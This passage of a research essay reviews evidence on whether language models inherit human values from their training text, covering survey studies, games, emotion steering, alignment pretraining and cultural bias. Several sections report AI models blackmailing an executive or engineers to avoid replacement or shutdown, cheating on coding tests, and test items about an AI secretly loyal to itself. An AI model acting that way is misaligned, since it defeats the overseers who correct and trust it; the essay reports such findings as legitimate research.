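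The first-option problem makes the base models' positions hard to trust. One survey question asks how important friends are in your life, with options running from "very important", scored 1, to "not at all important", scored 0. A base model that tends to pick the first option regardless of the question would therefore appear to care deeply about friends. Zhang and colleagues asked each question separately, which keeps earlier questions from affecting later answers but doesn't remove this bias.

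It's also doubtful that the scores measure the values they are named after. A majority vote among five language models determined which of Schwartz's values each question concerns. All five labeled the question about friends as concerning stimulation (excitement and novelty) and conformity. Benevolence, which Schwartz defines as concern for the people close to you, would have been a more obvious choice.

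The results for finished chatbots are easier to interpret. The advanced models clustered tightly near the edge of the human range, and most were closest to a profile shared by about 10% of people, who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. A model that simply reproduced the variety in its training text should be spread out more like the human population. Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to both pretraining and post-training.

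The imagined situations also test whether a value persists when circumstances change. Scores for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence hardly moved, while those for power, stimulation and hedonism shifted easily. We would expect a value that a model really holds to be steady in this way. But survey answers show only which values a model expresses, and a chatbot trained to sound kind would also give steady answers.

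### Predicting people in games

People's values also show in how they treat each other. In the four kinds of multi-round game studied by Shapira and colleagues, base models predicted players' choices better than tuned models in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. Players divided a sum of money that shrank with each delay, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller who might be lying about quality, or repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Their opponents were language models, though most players had no way of knowing this.

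For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people chose. The base models stayed ahead by 5 to 1 whether both models in a pair got the same plain prompt or both got the chat format, which only the tuned models had been trained on. The prompt's format therefore explains only part of the advantage.

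The base models' lead depended on the players having a history together. In the first round of the bargaining, haggling and trust games, the tuned models predicted people better in 130 of 218 comparisons. From the second round on, the base models did better in 169 of 182. By then, a player might have been cheated or treated generously, and could respond in kind. The tuned models also did better on single-round games and lotteries, where there is no history.

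In the single-round games, people tended to choose what game theory recommends, and tuned models' predictions were closer to those recommendations than base models' predictions were. The tuned models' success in these games makes it unlikely that tuning had simply damaged them, since damaged models should have done worse everywhere.

In bargaining, the base models' advantage grew with size. The median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion weights and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. This is consistent with larger base models learning more about how people respond to each other and tuning then hiding some of it.

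A base model can predict retaliation without retaliating itself. If a program played the choices the model predicted, it would punish cheats about as often as the model predicted people would, but the punishment would only express the human sense of fairness, or spite, of the player being simulated.

The study also doesn't test whether the model's own predictions favor fairness, since a model scores best when its probabilities match what people do, fair or unfair. Base models also won about 95% of the time when prompted to observe the game from outside and about 94% when prompted to be selfish, so their advantage doesn't seem to depend on taking a side. These results are strong evidence that base models represent how people act on their values, but no evidence that the models share those values.

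### Emotions that change what a model does

The closest evidence that something from pretraining drives a model's behavior concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions. They then ran the stories back through the model and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared in other settings where the emotion was relevant, even if the text didn't name it.

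The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual patterns. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive responsible. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail him, while strengthening the pattern for calm made it less likely to. In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Strengthening the desperation pattern made it cheat more, sometimes without any emotional language in what it wrote.

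When choosing between two activities, the model also tended to prefer the one that more strongly activated its patterns for positive emotions. Adding an emotion's pattern while the model read about an activity could change how much it favoured that activity.

The researchers think that the model learned these representations largely in pretraining, because they help predict what people write. Post-training then changed how active they were. For example, it made gloomy and reflective states more common and intense ones, such as exasperation, less common. On this account, the model learned from text that desperate people do desperate things, and this knowledge affected what the Assistant did.

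The pattern changed which action the model took, so it did more than represent or express an emotion. But the experiments used a post-trained model, which had learned to act as one character. In a base model, the same pattern might only help to predict what a desperate character does next. Researchers could test this by steering the base version in the same scenarios, once with an AI assistant in the main role and once with a human employee.

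An emotion is also not a value. Desperation can push an honest person and a dishonest one towards the same lie, so we can't infer from it what either was trying to protect. A value would have to persist from one scene to the next, but the patterns in Claude mostly followed whichever emotion mattered at that point in the text, including other people's, and did not record a lasting state of the model's own. The experiments don't identify a value that guides conduct, but they make it more plausible that pretraining could supply one, since it seems to have supplied emotions that guide conduct.

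## Whether changing the text changes the values, and whose values the text carries

If base models get values from their training text, different text should give them different values. Researchers can test this by changing some of the text and keeping the rest of the training the same. The largest experiments of this kind have added documents about AI systems.

### Adding documents about good and bad AI

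Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models misbehave partly because their training text contains so many descriptions of AI misbehaving. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model got only this ordinary text. For another, they replaced most documents about AI, about 9% of the total, with other documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving either well or badly when a lot was at stake.

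Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. Each document was based on one of 2,671 test questions and described an AI in a similar situation, which of two options it chose and why it rejected the other.

In one question, the model is an AI designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to its developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers counted how often each model chose the bad, or "misaligned", option. They averaged over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the options in reverse order, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. They also wrote 1,503 questions based on a textbook and made no documents for these. The base models chose the misaligned option this often:

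| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Bad AI added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Good AI added only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Documents about good AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular questions. Documents added at the end had a larger effect, even though there were only about a tenth as many.

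The score of 45% for ordinary text is less alarming than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most prone to favour an option because of its position, so it may have had no clear expectation of what an AI would do. Adding documents about badly behaved AI throughout training left the score near 50%. The scores of 9% and 73.5% are much better evidence that the documents changed what the models chose.

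Tice and colleagues then gave the models identical post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Much of the benefit of training on text about good AI survived. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on that text chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

But the model trained on text about AI behaving badly also did better than the ordinary model after post-training. With plain instructions, it chose the misaligned option 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. This shouldn't happen if a model simply takes on whatever character its training text describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

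The results also depend on the details of the training. A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* used about 560,000 synthetic documents. After post-training, and with the same prompt about being helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about good AI still chose the misaligned option 24% of the time. Without that prompt, the model trained on documents about bad AI chose the misaligned option 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model.

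### Expectations about AI or human values

The added documents describe AI systems, and the test questions identify the model as an AI. A network that only predicts text would respond the same way, because if millions of documents describe AIs that refuse power, the most likely continuation of a new story about an AI is that it refuses power. So the result doesn't show that the model has absorbed a value from people.

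People wrote almost none of the added text. The best test of human writing's influence was removing existing web text about AI, which lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. But even this tests the influence of what people expect of AI. To test whether human values carry over, researchers would need to change how people treat each other in the training text, leave the passages about AI alone, and see whether the Assistant's choices changed.

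A commenter on the draft suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The results from fiction support this: when Tice and colleagues added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, these worked much less well. They suggest this is because most of the text in novels is plot and scenery. The textbook questions are only a partial answer to the objection, since they have the same format as the other test questions and cover similar dangers.

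In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, a second on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

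On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, which tested for deception, blackmail and other behavior, the copies trained on either kind of document mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on documents about good AI. The three copies had about the same average score when they worked as agents, for example on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating.

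OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making the subject of alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaves. If so, much of the benefit doesn't come from the model adopting a good character. The result also fits the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than post-training does.

### How well the new values last

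Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a more specific value, compassion for animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on nearly 3,000 synthetic documents that linked this compassion with good results in business, science and other fields. The documents contained no instructions to care about animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and compassionate answers. It also showed more compassion for people.

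The comparison favoured the documents, which supplied about 27 times as many tokens of relevant training, yet their advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. An effect that fades with training on ordinary tasks is not much like a value, though the result might differ with more documents.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether a motive that a model learns from documents guides its choices. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some copies of a model on 190 million tokens of documents in which dispatchers follow a charter that gives each job to the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year. Other copies learned that dispatchers pick the cheapest crew.

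The researchers then finetuned both kinds on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the lowest price always led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the others chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The charter models kept following the charter even as doing so became more expensive. Since the examples were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports a similar result: two models with the same finetuning generalised to different values because earlier documents had explained the desired behaviour differently.

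So far, this looks like a value that persists when circumstances change. But when Baines and colleagues replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time. They also became much more sensitive to price. In conversation, they still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A few thousand words of contrary practice had separated the value that the model expressed from the one that guided it. (The 164 examples contained about 80,000 tokens, but most of those described the voyages rather than the choice.)

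Teaching a value earlier may make it last longer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents used to train 3-billion-weight models. Another language model wrote the comments in the voice of an assistant reflecting on the document in light of a list of principles. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only near the end for others, and all the models had the same post-training.

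The researchers then gave the models dilemmas they had not been trained on. In one, an AI discovers made-up results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The researchers used many such choices to rank 16 values for each model. Models that had seen the comments from the start put truthfulness and justice highest. Those that had seen them only near the end still favoured learning and creativity, as did models that had never seen them.

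This seems to conflict with the results from Tice and colleagues, where late documents had the largest effect on base models, but the tests differ. Late documents may be enough to teach a model what to do in situations like those they describe, while a broader change in priorities takes longer. The benefit of the early comments also shrank when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers in the same reflective voice. Early text can evidently shape a value the Assistant expresses later, but only if post-training connects it to the Assistant.

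### Partisan and historical text

Text that people wrote for their own purposes is a better test of whether human values carry over. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues further pretrained two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the politics of the new text, though mostly by a small amount. This showed that partisan text can change the opinions a model expresses, but the answers of a model that only predicts text and has no values of its own would move in the same way.

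A more drastic approach is to train a model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared its attitudes with those of GPT-5.5. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support her. Both models had to complete each sentence with a judgement and a reason.

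The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie answered that the death penalty for murder was justifiable and predicted that marriages between people of different races would fail. Its answers on spanking were mixed, but the one the researchers used defended it as a way to stop a child from doing worse. These are recognisably the attitudes of an earlier time, and the model expressed them without being instructed to.

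The results don't establish that talkie's answers reflect the opinions of people in 1930. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls first taken between 1936 and 1969, and on five of them talkie's answer matched the majority in the oldest available poll. Coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time. No polls on these subjects predate 1931, so the comparison can't show what people believed before then. Yakura and colleagues also chose subjects on which opinion is divided, so the ten disagreements don't show how much the models differ on morality in general.

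The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the text. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie and had much more post-training, and the researchers had to force it to take sides because it often declined to. The paper describes talkie as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another, so the attitudes it reports may not be those of a base model. If they came from the tuned version, modern values could have influenced them, because talkie's developers used a modern language model to judge its answers.

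Some later text had also entered the training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that talkie could name the US president in 1936. They tried to prevent such leaks in their own model, and limited its instruction tuning to words from the old source documents and a short list of common function words. They tested the model's knowledge of events but did not measure its attitudes.

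A much better comparison is already possible, because talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a second base model, with the same design and amount of training compute, for comparing old text with modern text. If researchers gave both models the twelve unfinished sentences, differences in their answers would be much easier to attribute to the text.

### Whose values the models express

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people around the world. GPT's answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). In a later study of five GPT models, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' values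 were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

An obvious explanation is that people in these countries wrote much of the training text, and some comparisons between models support it. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) tested five models and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the closest to WEIRD populations. The furthest were BLOOM, which an international project trained on 46 human languages, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

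But *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that three Qwen models still landed in the self-expression half of a map of world cultures, where Western countries tend to be. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, did not move towards Arab values. The paper concludes that the Western leaning reflects the test, which consists of ten questions in English, more than the training text. These findings are compatible, because Qwen may be less Western than GPT-4 without being close to people in China in its values, and a question in English may bring out the views of people who write in English.

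The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that placed them among Catholic European countries. Their answers also varied much less than people's do, so again the models don't seem to reproduce the variety in the training text.

Most of this evidence comes from post-trained models, so post-training could have produced the leaning. Newer comparisons also use post-trained assistants. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other assistants, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined the advice assistants give. In almost every comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models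 matched human responses better than their post-trained versions did, so assistants are a poor guide to base models.

In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), Rebecca Johnson and colleagues had GPT-3 summarise texts that expressed values from several countries. Some of the summaries shifted towards values common in the United States. Summarising is a more natural task for a text predictor than answering survey questions, but, as in Binz and Schulz's study, the version of GPT-3 they used may not have been a base model.

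*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites a study by David Rozado, who found that most chatbots leaned left politically while their base models were comparatively neutral. This suggests that much of the leaning comes from post-training. However, the base models that Liu and colleagues tested nearly always picked the first option whatever the question, and a model that does this can look politically moderate on a balanced questionnaire.

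### How text differs from the people who write it

Even a base model that matched its training text perfectly wouldn't match the population, because some people write far more than others and not everything they write ends up in the training data. Suppose person i writes nᵢ posts on a subject, a share kᵢ of them reaches the training text, and a share aᵢ of those disapproves of something. The share of disapproving posts in the training text is then

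Σ nᵢkᵢaᵢ / Σ nᵢkᵢ

Imagine a town of 100 people. Ninety are happy for shops to open on Sundays and write one post each about it. The other ten object and write 20 posts each. The objectors are 10% of the town, but they wrote 200 of the 290 posts, or 69%. If moderators delete half of the objectors' posts for being abusive, that share falls to 53%. A base model trained on the posts would learn 69% or 53%, depending on the moderators, and the posts would not directly show that only 10% of people object.

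This selection can be severe in historical text. Nearly 98% of the text that Luo and colleagues used comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. To influence their model, a person in 1850 usually had to publish a book that a library kept, which would have excluded most servants and farm labourers. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, notes that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. It also questions whether a model of texts is necessarily a model of the minds behind them.

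Developers of modern models select the text further. Minder and colleagues used a program to rate how harmful each document in their collection was, and it marked documents containing 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. They trained one model so that it learned nothing from these documents. A filter like this removes some cruelty from the training text, but it may also remove victims' accounts or arguments against cruelty, depending on how it defines harm.

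People also don't write about morality in proportion to how often it matters to them. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) cites estimates that only 2% to 5% of everyday speech and personal social media posts have moral content. Moral language was more common in the corpus's Reddit comments, partly because the researchers selected comments about social groups that people often argue over. A model trained on a lot of argument may therefore learn more about how people condemn each other than about how they usually get along.

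What people write can also differ from what they approve of, and both can differ from what they do. Many people disapprove of lying to get out of a party but have done it. When they write about it, they may choose the time the host found out, because it makes a better story. A base model might then condemn the lie in an essay, tell it in a text message, and have the host discover it in a short story. Each output could be an accurate prediction of human writing, but none alone would show what people value.

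Some of what people write about morality may also be false. Before talking to either model, the 240 people in the study by Yakura and colleagues thought on average that people cared more about being kind and honest a century ago. But the researchers cite surveys in which people's ratings of the morality of their own time have barely changed, and experiments suggesting that cooperation between strangers in the United States has increased. If people write about moral decline as readily as they believe in it, a base model will learn that people used to be better.

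Fiction adds its own distortions. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) compared Americans' answers to questions about gender roles, collected between 1990 and 2019, with those of film characters from the same period, and concluded that narrative sharpens gender gaps. Language models answered for the characters, so some of the difference may have come from the models rather than the films.

Still, text contains a lot of information about what people do, as well as what they approve of. That may be why base models predicted players better than chatbots did in the repeated games Shapira and colleagues studied. A base model's picture of human values may therefore be less flattering than a chatbot's and closer to how people act, at least in situations people often write about.

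## Whether the inheritance of errors is evidence for the inheritance of values

The argument from shared errors to shared values sounds simple: if models pick up people's mistakes from text, they should pick up what people care about too. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Base models have copied some reasoning errors from the people who wrote their training text.
2. Predicting text passes on whatever shaped the text, so people's values come through along with their errors.
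3. People's values are alike enough for a model to end up with one set of them.
4. A model that writes as someone with a value would write has that value.
5. What a model picks up in pretraining lasts through post-training.

Therefore, a chatbot built on a base model has human values.

There is good evidence that models copy bugs and popular myths from human text. The evidence that they copy habits of reasoning is weaker, because people and models may have found the same shortcuts separately. Even if models did copy such habits, values differ from errors in ways that cast doubt on each of the other premises.

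### Wants and mistakes in the same record

Imagine a café that lists two dishes, salad and then cake. A woman who eats there every day has ordered the salad thirty times. She may want to be healthy. She may love sweet things but always talk herself out of her favourite dish and order her second choice. Or she may not care what she eats and take whatever comes first. Then the café puts up a longer menu:

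| What explains her orders | Old menu: salad, cake | New menu: soup, cake, pie, salad |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to be healthy | Salad | Salad |
| She loves sweets but takes her second choice | Salad | Pie |
| She takes the first dish listed | Salad | Soup |

A program that learned to copy her orders from the old menu would output "salad". Depending on why she ordered it, the program would have copied a value, a mistake or a habit that is neither, and the record of her orders doesn't show which.

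If she orders salad again from the new menu, that shows she isn't settling for her second choice or taking the first dish listed, but not that she prefers salad. She might still love cake and always order the dish she wants least. If so, and if her tastes are the exact reverse of a health-conscious person's, the two of them will order the same thing from every possible menu.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general and that watching someone in more settings doesn't remove it. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. What she does in every situation is her policy π:

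π = p(R)

To infer what an agent wants, even an observer who knows its behaviour π perfectly has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. Any behaviour is consistent with any wants, because for every R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that some silly explanations are very short:

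- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π anyway.
- She wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and she succeeds.
- She wants only to avoid what π prescribes, and she always does what she wants least.

Any explanation has to produce π, and each of these adds only a few instructions to a program that does, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation possible. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite of what we thought and plans in the opposite way, also adds only a few instructions, which means that simplicity barely distinguishes a person's wants from their exact opposites.

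The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible one would have to describe every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But even an explanation that long may be the shortest one that produces such complicated behaviour, in which case a strict preference for simplicity could pick it over the silly ones. The reversed explanation would be about as short, and which of the two was shorter could depend on the programming language used to write them.

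A network can still copy π. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng that, for a simple class of rewards, matching certain averages of an expert's behaviour is enough to imitate the expert but not to identify the reward. This supports the inheritance account in one respect, because nothing about prediction would let a network pick up errors but not the effects of values. It also weakens the account, because the network receives the diner's orders but not her reasons, and her reasons determine what she chooses when the menu changes.

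Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that always aims for the best average outcome and knows that, for its usual patients, one treatment succeeds 40% of the time and another 60%. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Two accounts of the disease fit the earlier data equally well. Under one, the success rates become 20% and 80%, so the AI should stay with the second treatment. Under the other, they become 80% and 40%, so it should switch to the first. An observer can't tell which account the AI has learned. Past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, especially when the new condition was already common in the old data.

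The best reply from those who think models inherit values is that human text contains much more than a list of what people ordered. People write that they had the salad out of guilt, or that a friend always picks the first thing she sees. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can judge each other's wants and mistakes only because they share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as rational. A base model learns to predict sentences in which people apply those assumptions, so it can learn to separate wants from mistakes as people do without having to prove that this is the right way.

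Researchers also add such assumptions deliberately. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models stories in which someone asks for an opinion of a cake or a poem. The speaker's true opinion is between one and five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers assumed that the choice depends on a weighted sum:

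U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression made

They also assumed a fixed rule that makes better options more likely to be chosen, which amounts to picking the planner in advance. These assumptions let them work out the weights from the answers. The weights are only as reliable as the assumptions, which came from a study of how people speak.

Another option is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she'll probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, because he seems confident, that his hand is better. These motives are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same call through different reasoning, so someone who could read her thoughts could tell them apart. Doing this for a network would require knowing what its internal activity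 represents.

These replies support a weaker version of the second premise, that text can teach a model what people want, as distinct from what they do by mistake. But learning how people explain a choice, such as ordering the salad, doesn't give the model a reason to make the same choice.

### Errors people share and values they don't

An average over many authors preserves what they have in common. Suppose a training corpus has two equally large groups of authors (the numbers are invented). In both groups, 60% give the hasty answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. In one group, 90% support the death penalty, and in the other, 10% do. A model that knows nothing about the author should give the hasty answer a probability of 60% and support for the death penalty a probability of 50%. Once the context shows which group the author belongs to, the probability of the hasty answer stays at 60%, but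 the probability of support for the death penalty becomes 90% or 10%.

The model therefore picks up the error from the whole mixture of authors, but the opinion it expresses depends on which author the context suggests. A 50% chance of supporting the death penalty reflects a split among authors, not a moderate position that anybody holds. Always choosing the most likely answer doesn't help, because if 51% of authors supported the death penalty, the model would always support it, and the view of the other 49% would never appear in its output.

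Zhang and colleagues' chess models show when this kind of majority vote works. The model trained on the weakest players chose a strong chess engine's top move 22.6% of the time with ordinary sampling and 29.6% of the time at a temperature near zero. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. The vote improved play because the players were all trying to win but made different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the best of them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the moves in its training games were less varied.

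Chess provides a good reply for those who think base models inherit values. When people share an aim but make different mistakes, combining their behaviour removes many of the mistakes and keeps what serves the aim. A chess model need not want to win for this to work, but its moves come closer to those of someone who does. Most people want their children to be safe and dislike being cheated, so these values might come through more cleanly than errors that vary from person to person.

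The contrast between shared errors and conflicting values is also less sharp than it looks. According to *Which Humans?*, language models' performance on cognitive tasks most resembles that of people from Western, educated societies, so ways of thinking vary between populations too. People even disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

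When human writers disagree about a value, something has to select among their views, and post-training often does. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same base models on different sets of example answers, then asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a small Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, another copy of the model barely became more neutral, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

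People who think values are inherited can accept this. On the persona account, pretraining supplies the characters and post-training picks one, so the chosen character's values are still human. But the third premise then has to change, because a base model inherits a range of value systems, many of which conflict, and the errors it copied are not evidence of which one the finished chatbot will have.

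### One answer or many choices

If a model answers the bat-and-ball problem by writing that the ball costs 10 cents, the answer is wrong whether the model was careless or was portraying someone careless. But a model that writes "I would never deceive a customer" has only expressed honesty. For honesty to guide the model, it would have to stay honest in situations its text never described, including ones where lying would be advantageous. Researchers can therefore show that a model has a bias by asking one kind of question in enough different ways, but they can't use this method to show that it has a value.

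The study by Murthy and colleagues suggests that the values a model expresses are easy to change. They used a number between 0 and 1 for how a speaker wants to appear to balance being informative against being kind, where 1 means caring only about information and 0 only about kindness. In the earlier study of people, this was 0.49 for those told to be informative and 0.37 for those told to be kind. Chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI responded consistently to the same instructions, but more strongly than people did. That isn't surprising in systems trained to follow instructions, and the questions had no stakes. Still, the model probably doesn't protect a weighting that one sentence can change so much.

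Models have done worse in tests with higher stakes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. If a chatbot condemns blackmail when asked about it but commits it when threatened, its stated value didn't guide its behavior.

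But such a failure doesn't show that the model inherited no values. It may have inherited a concern for its own survival, which is a human value just as honesty is. Or it may have continued a thriller the way thrillers usually go. The blackmail fits both explanations, just as the salad fitted several. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* would lead us to expect something like the first. Its author thinks that a grandmother's love is about the closest people come to caring for others with nothing in return, and that very few people would die for their employer's benefit.

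Few people keep to their values under every kind of pressure, so a model that did would be unlike us. Steadiness may therefore be the wrong test of whether a model has inherited human values. A fairer test would put people and models in the same situations and see whether they give up honesty under similar pressure and for similar reasons. Text also shows people acting on the same value in many different settings, often against their own interests, so a network that predicts them well has to learn something that carries over from one setting to another.

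That is a good reason to expect more than isolated kind sentences. However, the network may be carrying over a prediction about a kind character, which stops applying when the context introduces a cruel one. So the fourth premise is more plausible for the characters than for the network that writes them. The distinction might seldom matter in a chatbot that plays one character nearly all the time, but it would matter most in the unusual situations where people would want to rely on the value.

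### What training removes

Post-training and longer reasoning weaken some but not all human-like errors. If this happens because the errors lower reward, values that lower reward may weaken too. Christian and colleagues' formula for training on rewards multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly rewards affect the probabilities.

Suppose that a model gives the hasty answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle 60% of the time and admits a fault in something it is selling 60% of the time. Developers then train it with β = 3. The correct answer to the puzzle earns one point more than the hasty one, and hiding the fault earns one point more than admitting it, because the sale goes through. In each case, the odds of 60 to 40 shrink by a factor of e³, or about 20, so the training reduces both the error and the honesty from 60% to 7%.

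If the developers add two points for admitting the fault, the honest answer comes out one point ahead and its probability rises to 97%. If neither answer earns more, the probability stays at 60%. These figures describe an ideal case, since in practice training on one kind of answer also affects others. But they show why, when a value is still there after training, we also need to know whether the training pushed against it.

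Training a model to prefer some answers over others often changes its positions only slightly. Bhatia and colleagues took models that had already learned from example answers and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried three training methods and measured the models' positions on abortion, immigration and climate change. The average probability of a supportive answer rose by between 0.01 and 0.27. The researchers call these changes minimal, which fits the smaller ones better than the larger. They think the changes were small because the better and worse answers in such datasets usually express nearly the same values. When they made a dataset in which the paired answers expressed different values, the training could change the models' positions, and the result depended on the method.

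Training pushed the reward models studied by Christian and colleagues partway towards each other's preferences. The Gemma-based model began to score words such as "choice" higher and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based one scored "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight training runs. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more in the end than the dataset or the method. These starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so their differences may not come from pretraining.

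The leanings are fairly durable, but so are some biases. Values might differ from biases because people want to keep them. Developers have a reason to reward honesty even when it loses a sale, and no reason to reward anchoring. Values can also give their owner a reason to protect them. Someone who values honesty may turn down a job that would make them less honest, but people don't try to preserve their errors in judging probabilities. A model that protected a value in this way would show a real difference between its values and its errors, though the value might not have come from people.

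Graders see only what a model does, so training aimed at one trait may strengthen another. If a diner always orders salad from a menu that lists it first, rewarding each order may strengthen a habit of taking the first dish. *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that many different reward functions can explain the same set of human preferences between answers. It argues that the most revealing pairs of answers are those where a model is uncertain or wrong, which is a reason to look for new kinds of examples rather than more of the same.

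This reply also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because if developers have to reward honesty to stop it from disappearing, a chatbot's honesty is evidence of what they rewarded as much as of what the base model inherited. The fifth premise holds best for values that training supports or leaves alone, but those are the cases where surviving training is the weakest evidence of a value.

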